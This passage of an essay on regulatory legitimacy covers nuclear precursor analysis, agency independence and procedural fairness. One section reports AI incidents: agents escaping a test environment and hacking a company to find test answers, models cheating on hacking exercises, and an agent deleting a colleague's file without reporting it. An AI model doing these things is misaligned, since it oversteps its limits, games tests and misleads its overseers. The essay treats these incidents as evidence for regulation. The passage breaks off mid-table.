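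Their reasoning was partly right, because surviving is some evidence of strength. Suppose the liner at Davis-Besse was equally likely to be strong, with a 1% chance of bursting in a year, or weak, with a 20% chance. Surviving the year would raise the probability that it was strong from 50% to 55%. But finding the cavity raised the estimated chance of a large break about 5,000-fold. People who feel reassured are ignoring this much stronger evidence of danger.

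An organisation can counter this by publishing the probability of disaster alongside its account of the event. Nobody was hurt at Davis-Besse, but an owner would need to know that the probability of disaster was 6 in 1,000 before it would check its other reactors.

### Counting precursors to judge a regulator

Precursors can also be used to hold the regulator to account. The NRC's strategic plan set a goal of no more than one significant precursor a year (NRC 1999). Davis-Besse was still the most recent significant precursor on the list the agency published in 2024. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) explains that the programme mainly measures the risk from all American plants together, which suits this purpose better than ranking individual plants would.

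According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), the programme received 165 event reports in 2024 and analysed 24 of them in more depth. Nine were precursors, and inspectors found a tenth that no event report had covered. The report counts 74 precursors over ten years, the lowest ten-year total in the programme's history. It finds no rising trend and concludes that the agency's oversight remains effective.

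The data support a weaker conclusion, that a large deterioration is unlikely but a moderate one could easily have gone unnoticed. Two of the 74 precursors account for about 65% of the total risk, so the count mostly reflects minor events. With only about seven precursors a year, a standard statistical test would miss a 50% rise over the decade about four times in five. Emergency generators were involved in 16 precursors in the last three years, which equals the highest three-year total on record.

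### Why pilots report to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before passing on a warning.

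The FAA will also normally not fine or suspend pilots for an unintentional violation they report within ten days, even if it learns of the violation in some other way. This immunity does not cover accidents or crimes.

Immunity gives pilots a reason to report, and sending the reports to a body other than the FAA makes the promise of immunity believable. If the FAA held the reports, pilots would have to trust every future head of the agency to keep that promise. The United States later used a similar arrangement for offshore drilling. Companies report equipment failures in confidence to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, whose *Precursor Safety Data Publications* include yearly reports on the equipment that keeps wells under control.

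This confidentiality makes the system somewhat less accountable, because the public can't find out who made a mistake and the regulator can't punish it. That seems worthwhile for honest errors, which punishment does little to prevent, but it would be wrong to give the same protection to a company that knowingly ran a plant with broken alarms.

### When more reports mean fewer accidents

A successful reporting scheme can make an industry look more dangerous. Suppose an industry has 1,000 incidents a year and workers report 20% of them. A new regulator halves the number of incidents and persuades workers to report 60% of them. Reports rise by 50%, from 200 to 300, even though incidents have fallen to 500.

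This makes real figures hard to interpret. The Department of Energy's *ORPS Fiscal Years 2022-2025 In Review* (2026) shows that reported events at the department's sites rose from 947 in 2022 to 1,104 in 2023, then fell to 917 in 2025. It advises readers to consider changes in workforce activity, operational demand and reporting practices before drawing conclusions. Late discoveries can also change old totals. In July 2025, NRC staff identified a 2023 event at a Kansas City hospital as possibly serious enough to report to Congress.

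An audit can distinguish how many incidents happen from how many get reported. In the invented industry, inspectors might search the records of a few randomly chosen sites and find 60 incidents, of which workers had reported 36. That suggests a reporting rate of 60%, so 300 reports would mean about 500 incidents. The inspectors must search independently of the workers' reports, because if inspectors and workers tend to miss the same incidents, the audit will overestimate the reporting rate.

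### The wrong number at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack and ignited. The explosion killed 15 workers and injured about 180.

The US Chemical Safety Board's investigation found that the refinery's injury rate in 2004 was the lowest in its history. In 2007, an independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker reported on BP's five American refineries. It found that the company had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that it was controlling the danger of fires and explosions.

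Most workplace injuries come from falls, cuts and strained backs. A company can reduce them with handrails and better gloves, but these don't prevent a tower from overflowing. The useful warnings at Texas City were that operators had let the liquid rise too high in most earlier start-ups, and that the same vent system had released flammable vapour several times in the previous decade. Both kinds of event were part of the sequence that led to the explosion, so reducing them would have made it less likely.

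An indicator that isn't a cause of the disaster could still be useful if one underlying cause drove both. For example, a careless company might have more falls and more explosions. But someone has to check that the two go together, and BP's refineries showed that they don't always. Oil companies now track the two separately. *Safety performance indicators* (2026), from the IOGP, the industry's international association, collects companies' accounts of fatal and high-potential process safety events, which involve leaks, fires and explosions.

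Even a good indicator tends to become less reliable once people are rewarded for improving the figure. The economist Charles Goodhart made this point about monetary policy in 1975, and it is now known as Goodhart's law. For example, a refinery manager who earns a bonus for having fewer leaks above 500 kilograms can replace old pipes, discourage workers from reporting leaks, or estimate a borderline leak at 490 kilograms. All three improve the figure, but only replacing pipes makes the refinery safer, and it is the most expensive option.

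The NRC faces a mild version of this temptation. Different plausible assumptions about Davis-Besse changed the result about fifteenfold, so in a less extreme case an analyst's choices could decide whether an event counts against the agency's own goal. Publishing the assumptions and keeping the analysts out of licensing make it harder to act on the temptation, but the NRC is still assessing its own performance.

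### AI incidents as precursors

Counts of incidents involving AI agents vary widely. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 unverified reports from public posts, 121 of which an AI classifier rated severe. The second list is about eighty times longer because its compilers used much looser criteria. Neither list gives an incident rate, since nobody knows how many tasks went well, and both will grow as more people use agents, even if the agents improve.

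A better method is precursor analysis, in which analysts ask what else would have had to go wrong for a near miss to become a catastrophe. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). An analyst would take the escape as given and estimate the chances that such agents would pursue something more harmful, that nobody would notice in time, and that nobody could stop them.

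No one has failure rates for those steps, so the analyst could not calculate a figure like 6 in 1,000, but could still record which safeguards failed, which held and which the incident never tested. If investigators did this the same way for every serious incident, they would learn whether the same safeguard kept failing. A regulator that had known about a repeated failure for a year and done nothing could then be held accountable for that specific inaction.

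### What a capability test can show

Tests before release provide evidence even if no incident ever happens. The UK's AI Security Institute uses a simulated corporate network, or cyber range, to find out whether models can carry out novel attacks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs on the institute's hardest range, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. With 12 successes in 12 runs, we can be 95% confident that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds on this range at least 78% of the time.

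A pass is good evidence that a model has an ability, but a failure is weaker evidence that it lacks one, because someone with better tools or more patience might have got it to succeed. A pass can also mislead when the model cheats. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of hacking exercises. The models passed 41.5% of them on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating included searching the internet for published solutions.

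A catastrophe would take more than a capable model. A regulator would also need to know whether real networks are as easy to attack as the simulated one, whether defenders would block the attack, and whether the model's safeguards would stop it from helping. Testers could study some of this directly by having professional defenders guard the simulated network during the test, or by comparing what novices achieve with and without the model.

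### From cheating to catastrophe

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models behave on 17 safety benchmarks. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and the worst model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 62.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it.

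Gray Swan files this benchmark under loss of control, which it classes as a catastrophic risk. Deleting a colleague's file is far from a catastrophe, so the classification needs an argument. The usual one, quoted in the headline of Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026), is that a model that cheats when little is at stake may do worse when the stakes are higher. Research that Anthropic published in August, which InternetUA also mentions, gives this some support, because models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. That suggests a common cause, but a regulator cannot infer from it how much safer a model becomes when its rate falls from 8% to 0.8%.

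A model that cheats a tenth as often may not be ten times safer. An average rate of 0.8% could mean that the model cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24, and that scenario might be the dangerous one. If a new model cheats a fifth as often as the last but people give it ten times as much work, total cheating doubles. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the UK institute's warning that the harm could grow even if the rate stays constant, because more capable models may find ways to cheat that are harder to detect. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

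Publishing a ranking gives developers a reason to improve their scores, so Goodhart's law applies here too. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, which makes it harder to train on them. Developers can still train against the general kinds of cheating that the benchmark covers, and the score may then fall faster than the model's underlying tendency to cheat.

The same tracker also measures failures that lie more clearly on the causal path to a catastrophe. A single request about biological weapons gets past the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra 2.9% of the time and those of Gemini 4 Neon 6.2% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of getting through after about 24 tries with the first model and 11 with the second. Stopping these attempts would directly block one route to disaster, although an attacker who gets past the safeguards may not get instructions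 that work.

A regulator could look for the missing evidence linking cheating on Gray Swan's benchmark to harm in ordinary use. Developers have logs of how their agents behave in ordinary use. With access to them, a regulator could count serious incidents per million tasks for each model and check whether the models that cheat most on the benchmark also cause the most harm. It would then have to repeat the comparison with models trained after the ranking became public, because developers had a reason to improve those models' scores.

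## Giving the regulator a democratic mandate

Tests and near misses can show roughly how dangerous a reactor or an AI model is, but someone still has to decide how much danger to accept. Unelected officials have no obvious right to decide that for everyone else, but elected representatives may be able to delegate that right to them.

Majone denies that legitimacy can be transferred along with power, and he counts the loss of legitimacy as a drawback of delegating, sometimes the largest one. He quotes John Locke, who argued that a legislature can't pass its power on to anyone else because it holds that power by delegation from the people.

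The democratic authority a regulator gets from a legislature depends on how much the elected politicians decided. The regulator gets less if they just tell it to protect the public, and more if they choose the level of risk themselves and can change their minds. A citizen who thinks a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of core damage is too high can then vote for people who would lower it.

### Tucker's seven conditions

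Tucker (2018) argues in *Unelected Power* that regulators' expertise, often cited as the reason to make them independent, does not justify independence by itself, because experts could publish their advice and leave the decision to a politician. He would insulate an agency from day-to-day politics only after wide public debate, and only if it meets seven conditions, which Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints from his book. Here is a rough assessment of three fields against those conditions.

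| Condition | Nuclear safety | Financial stability | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The legislature can specify the goal | Yes | Yes, but it rarely does | For some harms |
| Public preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost | Disputed | Mostly | Too early to tell |
| Politicians have trouble committing to a settled policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People confidently expect the agency's tools to work, and there are relevant experts outside it | Mostly | Partly | Disputed |
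| The agency makes no big choices about values, about who gains and loses, or about political power | Disputed | Disputed | No |
| The legislature can oversee the agency and, separately, judge whether the arrangement is working | Partly | Partly | Barely |
| Society can give officials enough esteem to keep them to the goal | Partly | Mostly | Unclear |

Nuclear safety does fairly well, but public preferences are less stable than they look. Almost everyone wants to avoid meltdowns, but people disagree about what to give up for that, and they change their minds. Germany's parliament extended the lives of the country's reactors in 2010. In 2011, after Fukushima, it voted to close them all, and the last three shut in 2023.

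Esteem is also harder to earn in this field. A central banker can become famous for low inflation, but hardly anyone hears of an inspector whose order prevented an accident, so inspectors have to earn their reputations mainly among other engineers.

In finance, Money and Banking finds the case for commitment compelling but several other conditions only partly met. US law doesn't specify how resilient the financial system should be, and economists can't yet predict how much a given rule will help. A resilience standard like the one Tucker proposes would fill the gap in the law, but legislators still couldn't judge the supervision until a bank failed, because supervisors have insisted that they can't publish the condition of individual banks. Tucker calls this a "trust us" regime and thinks it conflicts with democratic values.

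Frontier AI clearly meets the condition about commitment. A government may promise strict rules and then relax them when a developer warns that a foreign rival is about to overtake it. But for most of the other conditions, it is debatable whether frontier AI meets them. A legislature can specify a goal for some harms, such as help with biological weapons, but "preventing loss of control" is too vague to monitor. Outside experts exist, but the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says in its plan for federal regulation, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, that the deepest technical expertise is inside the companies.

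The most serious problem is that an agency that can block an AI model makes choices about values and power. It has to weigh, for example, faster drug research against easier cyberattacks, and it influences which companies and governments will have the most capable systems. Tucker would leave such choices to elected politicians.

Leaving everything to politicians brings back the commitment problem, though. Legislators could partly solve this by making the agency independent in its findings but not its decisions. An elected minister could decide whether to allow a model's release, while testers with secure jobs publish their results even if the minister dislikes them.

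### How much to write into the law

Legislatures often avoid deciding how much protection to require by writing a vague law. Tucker cites the US Environmental Protection Agency, which must protect public health with an "adequate margin of safety". The NRC's governing statute similarly requires "adequate protection" of the public, but Congress never said how much is adequate. The commissioners chose the 1986 safety goals themselves, so these goals, though central to American reactor safety, have only a weak democratic mandate.

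A more detailed law would give the regulator more authority, but it would be harder to pass. Majone notes that agreement is harder to reach once a bill spells out who pays and who benefits. Details can also go out of date. ARI would cover only developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations. But it warns that more efficient methods may let developers match the best models with less computing, so it wants the regulator to review the computing threshold on a fixed schedule.

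Under ARI's plan, Congress would list the risks that every developer must address, and the regulator could add to the list but not remove anything. The regulator would also update the safety standards, but could never let the public's margin of safety shrink. This would stop a future regulator from quietly weakening the rules, but it would also make it hard to correct a margin that turned out to be needlessly wide.

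### Boards, terms and budgets

Money and Banking lists Tucker's recommendations for how a regulator should be led. He wants a committee whose members each have one vote and serve long, staggered terms, so that no single politician can fill it with allies.

The NRC has five commissioners, and one five-year term ends each summer. A president who takes office in January and waits for vacancies therefore needs about two and a half years to appoint a majority. At the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, seven governors serve fourteen-year terms, and a president who waits needs about seven years. Longer terms make a policy more credible, but voters who want a different policy have to wait longer for it.

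Committees are also slow. During the Three Mile Island accident the NRC's five commissioners struggled to act together, and in 1980 President Carter gave the chairman sole charge of emergencies.

Legislatures also control regulators through their budgets. Tucker doesn't count the US securities regulator as fully independent, because Congress sets its budget every year and can punish decisions it dislikes. By that test the NRC was never fully independent either, because Congress approves its budget every year, even though the agency recovers nearly all its costs from the companies it regulates. Multi-year budgets would protect inspectors from a hostile committee, but would also weaken the legislature's control over an agency that wastes money or ignores its mandate.

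### Letting politicians overrule the regulator

Suppose a regulator closes three reactors during a freezing winter and the government thinks blackouts are the greater risk. In a democracy, someone elected should be able to reverse the decision. Majone argues that reversing it should be neither too easy nor too difficult. If a minister can overrule the agency without consequence, the agency isn't independent and its promises mean little, but if overruling it is almost impossible, it loses legitimacy.

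His example of a good balance is German merger control. When the Federal Cartel Office blocks a merger, the companies can ask the economics minister to allow it. The minister must first get an opinion from the separate Monopoly Commission, and the minister's decision is public. Ministers rarely overrule the office, although one did approve Daimler-Benz's takeover of the aerospace company MBB. The European Central Bank is at the other extreme, because every member state must consent to a change in its status.

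Private pressure is worse than either. Majone reports an allegation that the first head of Britain's National Rivers Authority resigned because a minister had pressed him to be lenient with a textile firm near the minister's constituency. Nobody could hold the minister responsible for a decision that officially belonged to the authority.

For the three reactors, the law could require the energy minister to sign a public order that includes the regulator's estimate of the added risk. If the order raised the chance of core damage that winter from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, voters would know who had accepted the increase and why. However, a popular minister may overrule the regulator and face no consequences, since even at 1 in 1,000 the winter will almost certainly pass without an accident.

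### Emergency powers

No legislature can foresee every danger. Tucker wants the law to specify in advance what happens when an agency could help contain a disaster but lacks the power. He thinks elected politicians, not the agency, should decide whether to extend its powers. If an action is technically legal but legislators did not foresee it when they passed the law, he wants the agency to consult leading politicians before taking it.

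ARI makes a more specific proposal, under which senior officials named in the law could order a developer to stop training or using a dangerous model. The order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force while judges considered the case, up to a fixed limit. The judges would need "substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm" to uphold it.

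That test could be too demanding for a rare disaster. Suppose a week's pause would cost a developer $50 million and would prevent a catastrophe costing $100 billion if one was coming. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 2,000. At a 1% chance, the expected benefit is twenty times the cost, but a judge might reasonably doubt that the danger is "imminent". The law should therefore set a minimum probability of harm, which should be lower for worse harms.

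### Expiry dates

A law can also make the regulator's powers expire unless the legislature renews them. ARI's whole scheme would end after nine years unless Congress voted to extend it. Its different parts would be reviewed in the later years, and the Government Accountability Office would examine each one before the deadline.

An expiry date renews the regulator's mandate, because legislators who had no part in the original law have to decide whether to keep it. This is valuable for AI, where the law's assumptions could be badly wrong within nine years. It also makes politicians pay attention to the regulator in years when nothing goes wrong.

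But a regulator that guards against rare disasters is most likely to seem unnecessary when there hasn't been one for years. Nine years without an accident would be weak evidence that the regulator works well, so Congress would have to rely on reviews and tests to judge it, while opponents could point to the lack of disasters as a sign that it isn't needed.

The regulator may also expire by accident. From 2007, federal inspectors checked whether American plants holding dangerous chemicals were secure against terrorists. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme, but one senator blocked a quick vote and the programme lapsed. A legislature can reduce this danger by requiring a vote every nine years but letting the regulator continue until the vote takes place. However, leaders who want to avoid the subject can then keep postponing the vote.

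### What the Supreme Court decided

Most of these safeguards depend on officials being able to refuse a politician's request and keep their jobs. For decades, many American laws let the president remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In 1935 the Supreme Court upheld this protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law.

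In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of misconduct, but told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against her in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) and overruled the 1935 decision. The majority held that the FTC uses executive power when it makes binding rules, enforces them and sues companies. It reasoned that the Constitution gives that power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove the commissioners at will.

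The ruling directly covers only the FTC. The justices declined to define the limits of executive power and did not settle the position of some specialised courts. On the same day they upheld the removal protections of the Federal Reserve's governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). That analysis concludes that the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of other commissions at will.

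The NRC is very likely among them, since it also makes binding rules and enforces them against companies. Justice Sotomayor's dissent named it as one of the bodies likely to become purely executive agencies. Ari Peskoe, a lawyer quoted in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026), was more cautious about the federal energy regulator. He said the ruling does not expressly end its members' protection, and that if a president fires one, a court may have to decide whether the protection still applies. The same is true of the NRC.

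The exception for the Federal Reserve is based on history, not on the kind of harm it prevents. Congress can now protect central bankers from the next election but probably not nuclear regulators, even though a promise to keep reactors safe for sixty years needs that protection at least as much as a promise to keep inflation low.

### The NRC since 2025

The NRC had lost much of its independence before the Court ruled. In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies, including the NRC, to submit their important rules to the White House for review. In June he dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving a cause.

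In between, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its rules. The White House's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* justifies this on the grounds that the country authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but the NRC had authorised only a fraction of that number since. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), the agency had 18 months to revise its regulations and had to balance safety concerns against the benefits of nuclear energy to the economy and national security. It also had to set fixed deadlines for licensing, including 18 months for an application to build and run a reactor.

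By September 2026 this work covered 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents, according to a letter to the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). The letter's main concern was radiation. The NRC had proposed replacing the requirement that plants keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" with defined thresholds.

In November the NRC narrowed the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts, to novel designs and other significant safety issues. Nieh and the committee's chairman both support the change in the NRC's announcement, carried by Newsroom America as *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). In June Nieh had defended the agency's autonomy with the phrase *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*, which Acharya (2026) uses as a headline.

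Some of this has a mandate from Congress as well as from the president. In 2024 the Senate voted 88 to 2 for an act directing the NRC to license reactors more efficiently and to avoid limiting the benefits of nuclear power unnecessarily. But the act did not direct the NRC to change the principle behind its radiation limits, and Congress did not choose the 18-month deadline.

It will take decades of accident records to tell whether American reactors have become less safe. It is clearer that the NRC has become less independent. It still has its own commissioners and statute, but the president decides how much resistance to allow.

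### Presidential control or insulation

Chief Justice Roberts argues that control by one elected person improves accountability because voters know whom to thank and whom to blame. He adds that insulated commissions are still subject to politics because they tend to fall under the influence of Congress. Justice Gorsuch agrees, noting that William Humphrey, the commissioner in the 1935 case, seems to have got his job through party loyalty. He also notes that even expert policymaking almost always involves trading one value against another.

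This argument is strong for nuclear power. An unelected agency can be too cautious, and Japan's long shutdown suggests that such caution can kill people. A president has to answer for high electricity prices as well as accidents, and so may weigh the two more fairly than inspectors whom the public blames only for accidents.

Sotomayor replies that presidents already had plenty of influence. They could choose the chair, shape the budget and remove a commissioner who neglected the job. Without protection from removal, the other safeguards fail, because a president can get round a rule reserving seats for both parties by firing everyone from the other party, and can cut short a fixed term at any time. Sotomayor fears that agencies could then punish the president's enemies and do favours for allies.

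Roberts's argument also assumes that voters can see whether a president has used power well. If a president turned the good nuclear authority in the earlier example into the poor one, the chance of a major accident during two four-year terms would rise from about 1.6% to 15%. Even so, 85% of such presidents would leave office without an accident, and many would have gained votes from cheaper licensing. If an accident happened later, voters would probably blame whoever was president at the time.

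Control by elected politicians therefore works best when it is public and applies to general rules. A president or legislature that raises the acceptable risk for all reactors makes a choice that opponents can see and attack. The power to fire commissioners at will also lets politicians influence individual decisions without leaving a trace. A commissioner who wants to keep the job may approve a doubtful plant without being asked. Majone warned about this private pressure, and a law on open overrides does little to stop it.

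The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still take back powers, require a minimum number of commissioners before an agency can act, or require a supermajority so that a decision needs at least one vote from the minority party. Each option makes it harder for one person to control the agency, but may also delay or prevent action. For a safety regulator, it would make sense to require a supermajority to relax a rule but let the chair alone order an emergency shutdown. A president could also publicly promise not to fire commissioners without cause, as Sunstein (2026) suggests in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, although no court could enforce the promise.

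### Can elected politicians judge rare risks?

One objection to basing a regulator's legitimacy on elections is that elected politicians also neglect rare disasters, partly because voters seldom reward them for prevention. People who are not yet born can't vote, and a legislature could give a regulator a clear mandate to leave them in danger.

Politicians' ignorance may be the easier part of this to deal with. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, argue that delegation amounts to abdication only when legislators can't learn enough to tell an agency's helpful actions from its harmful ones. Legislators can investigate for themselves (a "police patrol") or wait for a warning from someone who knows what the agency is doing (a "fire alarm"). Patrols take a lot of time and alarms take little, but the person raising an alarm may be lying, so legislators need to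 understand that person's motives.

When an agency guards against rare disasters, legislators will hear far more about its excessive caution than about excessive risk, even if it makes both mistakes equally often. A company that has waited four years for a reactor licence will complain to its senator, but nobody in a town will notice if a weaker rule raises the town's risk of disaster from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000.

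Legislators can correct some of this by setting up ways to hear from the other side. The NRC lets employees formally record their disagreement with a decision, and the senators' letter of September 2026 asked to see those objections. A legislature could go further by having such objections sent to it automatically and paying for a small staff of engineers to read them.

A lack of concern for future people is harder to correct, but legislators have occasionally bound a regulator to a standard that takes those people into account. In 1992 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set radiation limits for a proposed nuclear waste store under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and to base them on advice from the National Academy of Sciences. The academy advised protecting people for as long as the danger could last, up to about a million years. The agency chose 10,000 years. In 2004 a court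 rejected that limit because the agency had ignored the advice, and in 2008 the agency extended its protection to a million years.

The store never opened. Many Nevadans opposed it, the Obama administration tried to cancel it, and Congress stopped funding it. The waste stayed at power plants across the country.

A democratic mandate gives a regulator the consent only of people alive today, who can withdraw it. It doesn't make a risk estimate correct, and legislators who don't understand the estimate have consented to less than it seems. But legislators don't have to judge rare risks well every year. Politicians and voters care intensely about a danger for a few months after a disaster, and a law passed then can fund inspectors and protect their work long after most people have lost interest. Such a law may focus too much on the disaster that has just happened, so the regulator needs some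 freedom to look for other dangers.

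## Earning acceptance through open and fair procedure

A regulator that is free to look for new dangers will make decisions that no elected politician has settled in advance. It may take decades to learn whether those decisions were right, but people can see much sooner how the regulator made them. An open procedure lets outsiders find mistakes while officials can still correct them, and a fair one may persuade the losers to accept the result. A regulator can achieve either benefit without the other.

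### Spent fuel at Diablo Canyon

In December 2001, three months after the attacks of 11 September, the utility Pacific Gas and Electric applied for a licence to store spent fuel at its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant on the Californian coast. In April 2002 the NRC announced the application and invited requests for a hearing, so people could learn of the plan in time to object.

A local group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, complained that the environmental review ignored the possibility of a terrorist attack on the stored fuel. Consultation is a good way to find gaps like this, because people who live near a plant worry about different things from the people who run it.

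The NRC refused to consider the complaint and explained why in writing. It argued that an attack was too remote a consequence of granting a licence, that nobody could calculate its probability, that the law did not require worst-case analysis, and that a public process was the wrong place to discuss security. Written reasons let an outsider check whether a regulator's arguments are consistent with each other and with what it does elsewhere. The NRC granted the licence in March 2004.

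The group sued, and in 2006 a federal appeals court rejected all four of the NRC's reasons. The judges could not reconcile the agency's claim that an attack was remote and speculative with the "top to bottom" security review it was conducting against the same threat. They did not estimate the risk of an attack, and courts are much better at detecting that an agency has ignored a question or contradicted itself than at finding an error in a risk estimate.

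The NRC then did the analysis, concluded in 2007 that an attack would have no significant environmental effect, and left the licence in place. It withheld some of the supporting documents for security reasons. The group asked for a closed hearing where its representatives could examine them, but the NRC refused. In 2011, nine years into the dispute, the court sided with the agency, so the group could not fully check the analysis it had forced the NRC to do.

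None of these steps involves asking ordinary people what they would decide. South Korea did this in 2017, when a new president who had promised to stop construction of two reactors, Shin Kori 5 and 6, asked a citizens' panel whether to finish them. The panel's 471 members studied material from both sides for about a month and then met for a final weekend. Their support for finishing the reactors rose from 37% to 60%, and the government let construction resume. A panel like this can show what people think of a risk once they have heard the arguments, but it is unlikely to find technical faults. In his work on AI regulation, Abiri argues that panels add legitimacy only if their members are representative, the public can see the materials and proceedings, and officials must either adopt the recommendations or explain why not.

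### What outsiders need to know

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) set out a standard of normative legitimacy, or the right to rule, for bodies whose benefits are uncertain and whose goals people dispute. They wrote about international institutions such as the World Trade Organization, but much of their reasoning also applies to a nuclear authority.

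They argue that an institution should not persist in serious injustice and should provide benefits that people could not get from a feasible alternative. It should also act consistently with its own procedures and goals. They cite evidence that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund enforced its lending conditions less strictly on countries with powerful patrons.

Outsiders often can't tell whether an institution meets these criteria. Buchanan and Keohane therefore add that it must produce the information others need to assess and contest it. It may take a century to learn whether a nuclear authority makes reactors safer, but anyone can quickly find out whether it answers requests for its inspection data. Buchanan and Keohane think people should presume an institution is illegitimate if it persistently refuses such requests. They compare it to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic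 inspect the car.

Reporting to an official overseer is not enough for critics, because the overseer may be applying the wrong standard. The NRC's safety goals, for example, limit deaths but don't directly cover evacuated towns. If the agency publishes only its estimates of deaths, Congress can check whether plants meet the goals, but critics can't easily show how much the goals leave out. For them to do that, the agency would also have to publish its estimates of how much land an accident could contaminate.

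The information must also be usable. People must be able to get it at reasonable cost, someone must interpret it, and it must reach people able and motivated to hold the institution to account. An authority that releases 40,000 pages just one week before a vote does not meet these conditions.

Officials will still know more than any single critic, but outsiders each hold different pieces of information, and officials can't predict when someone will put them together. Buchanan and Keohane think this gives officials a reason to behave well. At Diablo Canyon, the NRC's refusal looked much worse once judges compared it with the agency's own security review.

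Their standard has a weakness when the danger is catastrophic. They allow that an institution could fall short on one or two of their substantive criteria and still be legitimate if the alternative were grim enough. A regulator that guards against meltdowns can always say that the alternative is grim. It should have to publish its reasons for saying so, and critics should be able to challenge those reasons as they would any other claim.

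### Nobody lives next to an AI model

Abiri offers three principles for making power over AI acceptable to the public. Integration means making important rules in forums whose authority people already recognise, such as a legislature or an agency's public rule-making process, instead of inside a company. Familiarity means explaining the rules in forms that people know how to use, with plain language, stable terms and a log of changes. Contestation means that someone affected by a decision can have an impartial body reconsider it on a published timetable, and can get a remedy if it was wrong.

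He gives a practical test for each of the last two. Ordinary people should be able to find the rules and predict roughly how they will work. Someone affected by a decision should be able to see how to challenge it and get a prompt answer. The reviewers need irrevocable access to the records, and an official's silence should not count as a refusal.

A right to challenge decisions works best when people know that a decision has affected them. An applicant who loses a loan because of an algorithm gets a letter, and a developer knows when a regulator blocks its model. But if the regulator approves a dangerous model, everyone's risk rises slightly and nobody is notified. Mothers for Peace could sue because its members lived near the plant, but people can't challenge the approval of an AI model on the grounds that they live near it. A right to challenge would therefore mostly correct excessive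 caution, unless the law also let public-interest groups challenge approvals or provided a paid advocate to do so.

### Does fair procedure win acceptance?

The experiments on this question measure perceived legitimacy, or people's willingness to accept a decision. They can't show whether a regulator has the right to make it.

The psychologist Tom Tyler is the best-known defender of the view that fair procedure makes institutions more legitimate in people's eyes. In two experiments and a survey reported in *Governing amid Diversity*, Tyler (1994) found that people who thought Congress made laws fairly regarded it as more legitimate, even after accounting for whether they liked the laws. Many studies of policing have since found a similar association between fair treatment and legitimacy.

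It is less clear that improving a procedure causes people to accept more decisions. In *The limits of procedural justice*, Thacher finds little evidence that deliberate efforts to police fairly make the public more cooperative. Nagin and Telep (2020) similarly doubt, in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, that research has shown that fair treatment by police reduces crime. People who already trust the police may simply see them as fairer.

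Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, ran 28 experiments in Sweden in which they varied the decision procedure. In one experiment, 1,001 adults said whether their municipality should ban begging. They then read that the municipality had or hadn't banned it, and that the decision came from either a referendum or the elected council.

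| | Effect on perceived fairness (0–1 scale) | Effect on acceptance (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|
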